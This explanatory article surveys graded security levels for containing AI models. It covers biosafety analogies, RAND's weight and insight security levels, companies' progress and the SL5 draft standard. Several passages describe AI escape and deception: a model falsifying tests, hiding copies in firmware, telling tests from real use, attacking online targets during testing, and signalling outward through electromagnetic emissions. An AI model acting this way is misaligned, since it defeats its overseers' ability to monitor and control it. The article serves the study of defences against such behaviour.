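# Security levels for AI containment, set by measured capability, training compute and model size

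## What is a security level for AI containment?

A security level for AI containment is one step in a graded standard for holding AI models. Each level specifies a set of protections or the kind of attacker they should withstand, and more dangerous models belong at higher levels. The idea comes from laboratories that work with dangerous microbes. AI companies began publishing safety policies along these lines in September 2023. Twelve had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

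Any standard that sets security levels for AI containment has four parts: a trigger, a set of levels, the controls that each level requires, and someone who assigns the level. The trigger is the measured property that determines a model's level.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Holden Karnofsky described a standard with a single threshold. It applies to any model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model until it can.

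A tiered standard arranges several such conditions in levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, commits its signatories to tiers based on model capabilities, though they may add other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. In the twelve policies METR compared, the developer initially assigns the level, though all include some plan for internal or outside oversight.

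### Weights, parameters and training compute

An AI model of the kind these standards address is a long list of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the output. People call the numbers parameters when they count them, and weights when they mean the file that holds them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank paper on openly released models, describes weights as the numbers that define a model's behaviour, so whoever has the file has, for most purposes, the model. The file for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

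Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The parameter count measures the size of the trained model. A developer can get both numbers from its own records, which is a large part of their appeal as triggers for a security level.

### Theft, escape and misuse by customers

Containment means the measures that restrict a model and its weights to the locations and uses their holder has authorised. These measures are meant to stop an outsider, or an employee helping one, from taking the weights, and to stop the model itself from acting beyond its limits, for instance by copying itself to another machine.

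Microbiologists make a similar distinction. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as the prevention of unintentional exposure and release, and biosecurity as protection against unauthorised access, theft and misuse. The parallel is good for theft but looser for escape, because a virus does not plan its escape. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected that an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks, probably would. It might falsify its tests, hide dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, and break into computers on the internet. They based this on a theory that almost any goal gives an advanced system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Even if the theory is wrong, they argued, it still gives an upper bound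 on how hard the problem could be.

Some defences work against both theft and escape. Disconnecting a machine from the internet hinders both a remote thief and a model that is trying to get out. But Babcock and colleagues pointed out that disconnection does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from the model inside. Rules about which staff may touch the machines also help against both dangers, since an employee could release a model out of ideology, under pressure from a foreign intelligence service, or because the model persuaded them. Other defences address only one danger. Encrypting the stored file hinders someone who copies it but has no effect on a model that is already running.

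Limits on what users may ask are a separate matter. A customer who gets a chatbot to help with a weapon has not stolen the model or moved it. Developers respond to this risk by training models to refuse, monitoring requests, or trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. METR counts these measures separately from the security of the weights. All twelve company policies included limits on use, and all but that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, included weight security.

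The two kinds of protection are still linked. Karnofsky noted that anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Even refusals that no user could talk their way around would offer little protection once the weights leaked. Perfect containment, in turn, does nothing to stop a paying customer with bad intentions.

### The four biosafety levels

The CDC, the US public health agency, teaches laboratory workers a scale of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. The level depends mainly on how easily a microbe infects people, how severe a disease it causes, how readily it spreads, and what work the staff will do with it. Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more. The table combines the CDC's examples with fittings from a chart that North Dakota State University reproduces from the US biosafety manual.

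| Level | Microbes | Example | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Minimal hazard to healthy adults | Harmless *E. coli* | An ordinary bench; coats, gloves and eye protection as needed |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazard, usually native to the region | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Coats and gloves as a rule; ventilated safety cabinets; an autoclave to sterilise waste |
| BSL-3 | Serious or lethal disease through the air | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Respirators where needed; self-closing double doors; inward airflow with no recirculation |
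| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with high airborne risk and no vaccine or treatment | Ebola and Marburg viruses | A change of clothes on entry and a shower on exit; sealed cabinets or full-body pressurised suits |

The people who assign the level are mostly local. CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from the manual's fifth edition, gives the job to the laboratory director or lead scientist and recommends that a biosafety professional and an institutional committee review the result. Some experiments with recombinant DNA also need approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health. The manual has no legal force. The foreword to the current edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes it as advisory.

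*Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, reasonably argues that laboratory staff have an obvious stake in the precautions because they would be the ones to catch the disease. AI developers face less immediate personal danger, so equivalent rules for them may need to be binding.

The risk of working with a microbe depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as on the microbe itself, so biosafety specialists argue against assigning a level from the microbe's name alone. Earlier editions of the WHO manual sorted microbes into four risk groups and laboratories into four levels, and WHO came to think this had misled people into treating the two as equivalent. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* gives the example of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*,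 which poses a different risk in a sealed culture than in a concentrated pellet that someone is breaking up with sound waves. CDC cites experiments in which a device that does this produced about 200 times as much aerosol with maximum aeration as with minimal aeration.

WHO moved to case-by-case risk assessment in the 2020 edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, with core requirements for every laboratory and two further tiers. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a guide from the biosafety association ABSA, matches the old BSL-2 and BSL-3 material to "heightened control measures" and BSL-4 to "maximum containment measures".

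AI developers have borrowed the older, simpler idea of a biosafety level. Anthropic, for example, modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels. A level that depends on the model alone would repeat the mistake WHO was trying to correct, because the same weights pose a different risk when they answer typed questions than when they run unmonitored with a command line and an internet connection.

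### Where the comparison with microbes fails

A more serious difficulty is that a pathogen's traits are largely known before work begins. A scientist who plans to grow *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, can look up how it spreads, how long it survives outside a host, and how many inhaled particles are enough to infect someone (roughly ten). This information comes from many years of disease records and laboratory accidents.

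A newly trained model has no such entry, so its developer has to test it to find out what it can do, and the result holds only for the model as tested. Karnofsky warned that an ability that doesn't show up in tests might appear with different prompts, more tools, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A model can therefore become more dangerous as the methods for using it improve, even if its weights don't change.

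They also reported that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. This problem has no close parallel in biology, since a bacterium does not behave differently because someone is assessing it.

The contrast is one of degree, however, because biologists also meet unknowns and have rules for them. CDC advises treating an unidentified patient specimen as BSL-2 material unless something suggests a more dangerous agent. A close relative of a BSL-4 microbe stays at BSL-4 until data justify a change, and a scientist who has weakened a pathogen needs experimental evidence before relaxing the precautions. CDC cites several reports of engineered microbes becoming unexpectedly more virulent, including a mousepox virus that overcame the inherited resistance of mice after researchers gave it a mouse immune gene. CDC therefore treats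 risk assessment as a process that continues throughout the research.

Most biology laboratories work with agents that others have already characterised, but every new frontier AI model has unknown properties. The biosafety rules most worth copying are therefore probably those for unidentified and newly engineered agents. The familiar system of four biosafety levels is less useful for AI than it looks.

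Setting every unknown at the top level would also carry risk. CDC cautions that safeguards stricter than the hazard warrants add expense but little safety, and that staff may work around those they find burdensome.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

The same worry shaped one of the early graded schemes for AI. Babcock and colleagues feared that if a containment system became too burdensome, someone would disable a critical safeguard to get on with the work. Earlier writing had mostly assumed a superintelligent system, for which any theoretically possible escape route counts as a real one. Babcock and colleagues accepted that standard for the worst case, but also asked what researchers would tolerate in less extreme situations.

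Heavy containment, the standard for a superintelligence, requires strong theoretical reason to believe that the system cannot get around it. One example restricts the output to a few yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled so that the system cannot use them to manipulate anybody. Another runs the whole model in encrypted form, using a technique that computes on data without decrypting it. Such measures are a severe burden, and Babcock and colleagues thought that a team in a competitive field would fall behind if it adopted them.

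Medium containment is for researchers who know they may be dealing with a human-level system. It adds costs, but the total stays within the same order of magnitude as the cost of working without it. Possible measures include specialised hardware, independent real-time supervision with regular drills, and preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

Light containment is for people who do not expect to build anything dangerous, so it has to be simple and convenient. It relies on ordinary tools such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs). It is meant to hold a system that turns out more capable than expected until the team notices. Babcock and colleagues noted that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within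 the previous two years.

The three grades nest as biosafety levels do, with light containment using some of the layers of medium, and medium some of the layers of heavy. But biosafety levels are based on hazard, whereas light and medium containment are based on how much inconvenience researchers will tolerate. In one of the paper's examples, a reliable mechanism that uses little computing power but doesn't work with researchers' preferred software counts as medium containment until someone fixes the compatibility problem. It could then move down a grade, even though it would protect exactly as well as before.

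Starting from cost made some sense, since a safeguard that nobody uses protects nothing. But the scheme depends on researchers' beliefs about their own system, so a team that wrongly thinks its model is harmless will choose light containment. Babcock and colleagues left the question of which level a given system needs to future work. They wrote that answering it would mean finding upper and lower bounds on how well a system of a given intelligence can discover particular kinds of security flaw.

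They had levels and controls but no trigger for assigning a model to a level. RAND, a US research organisation, later gave the levels a firmer basis by ranking them by the attacker each should withstand, but that ranking does not determine which models belong at each level. Possible triggers are training compute, parameter count, training data, a general capability score, and tests for specific dangerous abilities.

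## What must each security level withstand?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Each level should prevent a certain class of attacker from stealing the weights. SL1 should stop an amateur, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide for security teams and stressed that they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

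### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind a single operation and called the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the definitions unchanged. The table shortens them.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
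| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's own access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
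| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

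The top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. The same country can therefore attack at either level, depending on how highly it prioritizes the target.

The budgets understate what a state can do. RAND pointed out that a state that already has the tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would cost to develop that attack from scratch. The classes also date from 2024, and AI has since made some attacks cheaper. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the security of AI companies, the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, one skilled person with a good model may now manage some of what used to take ten professionals. The levels would then need stronger protections to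 stop the same attackers.

### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, industry security specialists and senior employees of frontier AI companies. From these interviews and a literature review, it listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from stolen passwords and flawed software to compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and bribery of staff. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. It also included some newer methods, mostly specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

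The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They imagined one operation against an average technology company with SL1 protections, and counted it as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even without completing the theft. RAND first placed the defence against each method in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1, then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

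These scores are informed judgements, which RAND described as a centre of mass of opinion rather than a true average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. They agreed more about weak attackers than strong ones, and more about ordinary hacking than about spying or physical intrusion. RAND thought the scores might be too low, because many of the most advanced operations never become public.

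The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they disagreed about SL3. Some thought its measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, like biosafety levels. For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark listing the minimum measures it would expect to find. The benchmarks show which steps are expensive but give no dollar figure for any level.

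SL1 is roughly the security a company gets from using a large cloud provider and ordinary security products sensibly. Staff log in with a second factor as well as a password, can access only what their jobs require, and leave a record when they open sensitive files. RAND advised companies at this level to buy standard tools, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws. SL1 costs little but reliably stops only the most trivial attackers.

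SL2 must withstand competent professionals looking for an easy target. The developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, monitors copies across its network, manages the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and brings in outsiders to review its defences. Most of these measures are established good practice, and the hard part is applying them everywhere. SL2 does not address insider threats, which RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

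SL3 must also withstand insiders and organised crime. Staff work with the weights through software designed to make copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer reduces the number of people with access, searches its data centres for hidden devices, and pays an elite outside team to attack its systems after giving the team the design and code. Suppliers need equally strong security. RAND also called for two independent layers of security, because these attackers may have access or knowledge that the defenders did not expect.

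RAND expected SL4 to require significantly larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and possibly changes to the way data centres are set up. State hackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else does, so RAND no longer trusted software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The developer isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave it. At one megabyte a second, for example, two terabytes would take about 23 days to copy out. Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, protects the weights while the model is running, which encrypting the stored file cannot do. The developer also tests employees' integrity occasionally, vets its investors, and increases the number of independent security layers to four.

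At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve users. Everyone who enters the room that holds the weights is supervised, and even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out. Hardware and software come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and there are eight independent layers of security. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault, so the developer has to accept longer outages. Even with these measures, RAND defined SL5 only by a plausible claim to stop most of the relevant attacks, whereas it defined the first four levels by attacks that a system can likely stop.

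The experts disagreed most about the measures that slow research. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about caps on output, which some considered cheap and very effective and others useless and harmful to legitimate work. RAND thought better interfaces could ease the first dispute by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

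Spending more on one kind of defence does not make up for neglecting another. A developer with excellent network security could still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a less protected machine.

### Who wants the model?

RAND's scale ranks attackers, not models. A company could keep a harmless model at SL5 or a dangerous one at SL1 without contradicting the scale. RAND wrote that the levels do not in themselves imply what security outcomes are required. It expected that assessments of each model's risk might one day determine those requirements, and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until someone had assessed them. A containment standard that uses these levels therefore needs a separate rule for matching models to them, and some developers' policies now include one.

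A rule for assigning security levels has to consider who would want the model as well as what it can do. Suppose one model is very good at finding flaws in software, and another can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. An intelligence agency would have an obvious use for the first. The second would be of little use to a state that already employs microbiologists, but very useful to a terrorist group. SL3 may be enough for the second model if its likely thieves all belong to OC3, even though its theft could kill more people than theft of the first.

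That reasoning depends on what a thief would do with the weights. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* favours SL3 for the models of its time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use. Its author thinks that being assured of safety would take SL5, but that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would rush ahead.

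The developer's location matters too. RAND mostly assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret, but warned that a company would find it much harder to stay secure in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders.

The incentive to steal a model can also change while the model stays the same. According to a security blogger's summary of a company document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as other routes to its models close. These routes are closing partly because of stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. A developer that makes its product harder to abuse may therefore have to guard the weights more heavily. But once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding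 its own copies achieves nothing.

The scheme does not cover escape. RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, so none of its five attacker classes is the model itself. A model trying to copy itself elsewhere would start inside the defences, with whatever access its developer had given it. Models have already attacked real systems during testing. According to the same blogger, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, using several models with internet access. In ten runs a model took action against real targets online, and in the most serious case it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A standard covering both theft and escape would have to decide which class of attacker the model most resembles, and RAND's definitions give little help because they are based on staff and budgets.

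### Why know-how is harder to hold than weights

A thief who cannot get the weights might steal the methods for making them. RAND set this problem aside in 2024, partly because a model's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied it in July 2026. They define "algorithmic insights" as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better training method or a new way of selecting data.

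Theft of algorithmic insights is serious because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief who steals weights has one working model immediately. Applying a stolen insight takes enough chips, data and skilled staff, but a thief who has them can reuse the insight in every later model.

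RAND's approach to protecting weights takes advantage of their size and of the developer's ability to keep them in a few places. An algorithmic insight, by contrast, may exist at once in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of employees. Some insights fit into a few lines or a short conversation, so a cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a weights file for weeks would not keep them from being stolen. The most valuable insights are no easier to defend. The attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, a case that *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among past security lapses.

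Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They identified 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from the earlier framework. The six new ones are surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, former employees, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, mostly because they depend on careless people or badly configured systems and need little skill. They worried most about human intelligence, which here includes an employee saying too much at a conference.

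The resulting scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, designed to withstand the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the corresponding protections for weights. The main method is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know the whole.

- ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams begin to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
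- ISL3 creates formal compartments with codewords and lists of approved people. It also bans personal devices for AI research and introduces systems that watch for unusual behaviour by staff. Researchers start to notice the constraints, though defence contractors already work under similar ones.
- ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption, so that a planted employee should reach only one area. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review.
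- ISL5 confines the work to approved secure sites, with no remote work and possibly living quarters on the premises. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, a severe handicap in a field where progress often comes from combining ideas.

The experts largely accepted that the higher levels were costly and that strong protection needed them, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption for a particular company. Conventional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of measures such as soundproofed rooms, which most experts with an intelligence background considered essential.

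A developer may reasonably choose different security levels for its model weights and its research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. But a rival with enough computing power might then rebuild something close to the protected model from insights the developer's researchers had let slip. Strict containment of the weights therefore delays a rival less when the insights are easy to obtain.

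### What developers have achieved so far

Most public evidence of developers' security comes from the developers themselves, and Anthropic has published some of the most detailed. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls protecting models under ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards the company then used. They include limits on the rate of outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and a rule that staff devices can run only pre-approved software. The controls were meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, including cybercriminals and corporate spies.

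Anthropic's stated goal excludes attacks by state-sponsored programmes that specifically target it, about ten other organisations with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. The last group covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The goal falls short of RAND's SL3 on insiders, because SL3 is meant to withstand them and its definition of the attacker gives a senior member of the research team as an example.

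Some of Anthropic's controls go further than SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the rule on pre-approved software belongs to SL4, and that the limits on outgoing data are a step towards the hardware caps RAND wanted at that level. It places frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall, though it cites no assessment and acknowledges that OpenAI has disclosed less detail. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, puts most of them at SL2 to SL3. The best estimate for Anthropic seems to be around SL3, with a weakness against insiders. Any estimate for the other companies is closer to a guess.

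There is better reason to think that nobody has reached SL4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet withstand state attackers using novel chains of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic knows less about its rivals' security than about its own, but it had little to gain from admitting its own shortfall.

Anthropic has also had lapses that people could exploit without a state's resources. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to gain access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic ended the access on the day it found out, and that nobody took any weights. The incident was a failure to control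 who could use the model, and is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weights.

SL5 will take longer to reach. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not currently possible, and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to implement all the measures. No off-the-shelf product could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND left out measures that depended on new scientific research, but many of those it included still needed engineering, especially for models that must keep serving customers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that the work could take five years. The SL5 Task Force is drafting a standard for SL5. It brings together more than 50 participants from AI companies, government and the chip industry, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security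 Level 5 Taskforce*.

Anthropic has begun to test what isolation would involve. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity, though its October update gave no figure for that loss. It had also explored which of the systems that take longest to change it would need to alter before it could work without outside networks. It had given physical security less attention, but planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. A broader programme to strengthen its internal systems has a target date of July 2027.

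## What would borrowing from classified facilities require?

Anthropic's experiments with isolated networks are an early attempt at what governments have done for decades. The United States grades its secrets by the harm a leak would do, limits the most sensitive ones to named people, and keeps the work on them in specially built rooms. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard adapts much of this system for AI companies. A company can copy the labels and the rooms, at some cost, but not the security clearances, which only a government can grant.

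### Levels and compartments

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification in the US, based on the damage that disclosing the information could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

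These levels are based on how much harm a leak would cause, while RAND's are based on how strong an attacker to prepare for. An AI developer could use both kinds of label.

Only the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may first classify information, and only if the government owns or controls it or it was produced for the government. A company therefore cannot legally classify its own weights, and an official could do so only if the model came under government control, for instance through a contract. A company can still use similar labels internally, but it would have to enforce them through employment contracts and trade-secret law, without the special penalties for leaking state secrets.

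The order requires officials with significant doubt about the right level to choose the lower one. That makes sense for a government that owes its citizens information, but for an untested AI model, the biosafety practice of assuming more danger until data arrive seems safer. The order's procedure for contractors is a better precedent for AI. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classification, but has no authority to classify it, must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

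A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular file at that level, the person also needs a work-related reason, known as a need to know. Some files are also in compartments, and only people approved by name for a compartment can see the files in it. The best-known compartments hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government summary of personnel vetting, lists SCI among the accesses that supplement a clearance.

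According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, a candidate for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) needs a nomination, a background investigation and the approval of the agency that controls the information before receiving authorisation for a specific category.

### Who may read which file

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, put the access rule into mathematical form in 1973. Each person *p* has a level L(*p*) and a set of compartments C(*p*), and each file *f* has a level L(*f*) and a set C(*f*). The person may read the file only if

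L(*p*) ≥ L(*f*) and C(*p*) ⊇ C(*f*).

A person can access a file only if their level is at least as high as the file's and their compartments include all of the file's. Need-to-know rules can restrict access further.

Suppose an AI company borrows the government's terms. It labels a model's weights Top Secret in a compartment called WEIGHTS, its biology test results Secret in BIO, and its training code Secret in CODE. The table applies the rule to four employees.

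| Employee | Level | Compartments | Weights | Biology results | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server engineer | Top Secret | WEIGHTS | Yes | No | No |
| Biology tester | Secret | BIO | No | Yes | No |
| Training researcher | Secret | WEIGHTS, CODE | No | No | Yes |
| Risk analyst | Top Secret | WEIGHTS, BIO, CODE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training researcher is in the right compartment for the weights, but their clearance level is too low. The server engineer has a higher clearance level than the biology results require but is not in the compartment for those results.

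Suppose the risk analyst uses details from all three files to write a report on whether the model is safe to keep. Under the executive order, anyone who draws on classified sources must carry the sources' markings over to the new document. The report is therefore Top Secret in all three compartments, and the analyst is the only one of the four who can read it. With strict compartments, the document that describes the whole danger has the fewest readers. The order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new.

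Bell and LaPadula added a rule that once a person or program has read a restricted file, they may write only to files with at least the same restrictions. Without this rule, a malicious program running under the analyst's account could copy the weights into an open folder. Information can move to less restricted files only when somebody with authority releases it.

Language models complicate both rules. A user can read a model's answers without seeing its weights, so the company needs one label for the weights file and another for the service. A model trained on documents from several compartments might also reveal any of them to any user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for control over the use of sensitive insights as training data, starting at ISL2, their second level of protection for research know-how. An internal assistant that can search every document would raise the same problem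 unless its searches were limited to documents the user may read.

### How a question crosses between compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show what borrowing from classified facilities would mean for daily work by following one request through each level at an imaginary company. A training team has a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

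With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee, or a thief with any employee's password, can still open the recipe. At ISL2 Chen asks a manager, and the training team sends a summary of the one relationship that matters.

The company formalizes this arrangement at ISL3. The recipe belongs to a compartment codenamed ALPINE, and a member of ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system raises an alert because no information has passed between these two teams before. At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every server on Chen's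 team would learn nothing more about ALPINE.

At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. An administrative office passes on the request, two researchers write a summary in response, and a security officer reviews it. The summary then travels on a storage device under a two-person rule.

From ISL2 upwards, Chen gets much the same answer, but each level adds delay and protection. In this example, though, Chen already knows that the recipe exists and what to ask about it. Researchers often find useful connections by coming across work they were not looking for, and a system of approved requests does not allow for that. Compartments therefore probably hinder research more than the example suggests.

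### SCIFs

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705* allows people to process, store, use or discuss Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) only in an accredited facility, called a SCIF. Because the rule covers conversation, an AI company that adopted it could not let researchers talk about protected work over lunch or on a call from home.

The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets the construction rules for these rooms, known as SCIFs. The rules are meant to prevent intrusion, accidental observation and "compromising emanations", the electrical and radio signals that can reveal what a machine is processing. Under Defense Department design criteria on EverySpec, a library of technical standards, sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a SCIF, but Secret and Top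 Secret information does not necessarily require one. A company could likewise reserve these rooms for its most sensitive compartments.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June without changing the version number. The updated draft lists 43 controls in ten families, which add to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Companies would also need most of the controls in the government's existing high-security standards.

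The design has two layers. The outer layer is the SL5 Network, where a company develops, trains and runs its most protected models, and it has no connection to outside networks. It contains smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Code may enter an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively there.

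Researchers do their quicker experiments in the rest of the SL5 Network. They can send questions to a model in an enclave and receive answers, but hardware limits how much data can come out. RAND had suggested such an interface. Models may also write and run their own experiments in this outer area, within confined environments.

Every machine with access to the protected information must be in a Red Zone, a space built to SCIF standards. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with sound insulation. It has no windows unless safety rules require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is left out, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. Black Zones, which have no network path to the protected information, can be in the same building.

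The draft is stricter than the rules for SCIFs in some respects. Ordinary SCIFs need hardened, alarmed cable routes only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone. Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models must cut the power of electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies.

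The Task Force gives two reasons for the shielded racks. A state could extract secrets from a machine's emissions, and an advanced model might deliberately vary those emissions to communicate with someone outside, which is a form of escape. In the talk *Security*, Task Force co-lead Thiergart (2025) recommended treating AI models as a new kind of insider threat. Thiergart did not think any design could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thought strong containment could provide time to find better solutions.

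### Five staff levels and two-person rules

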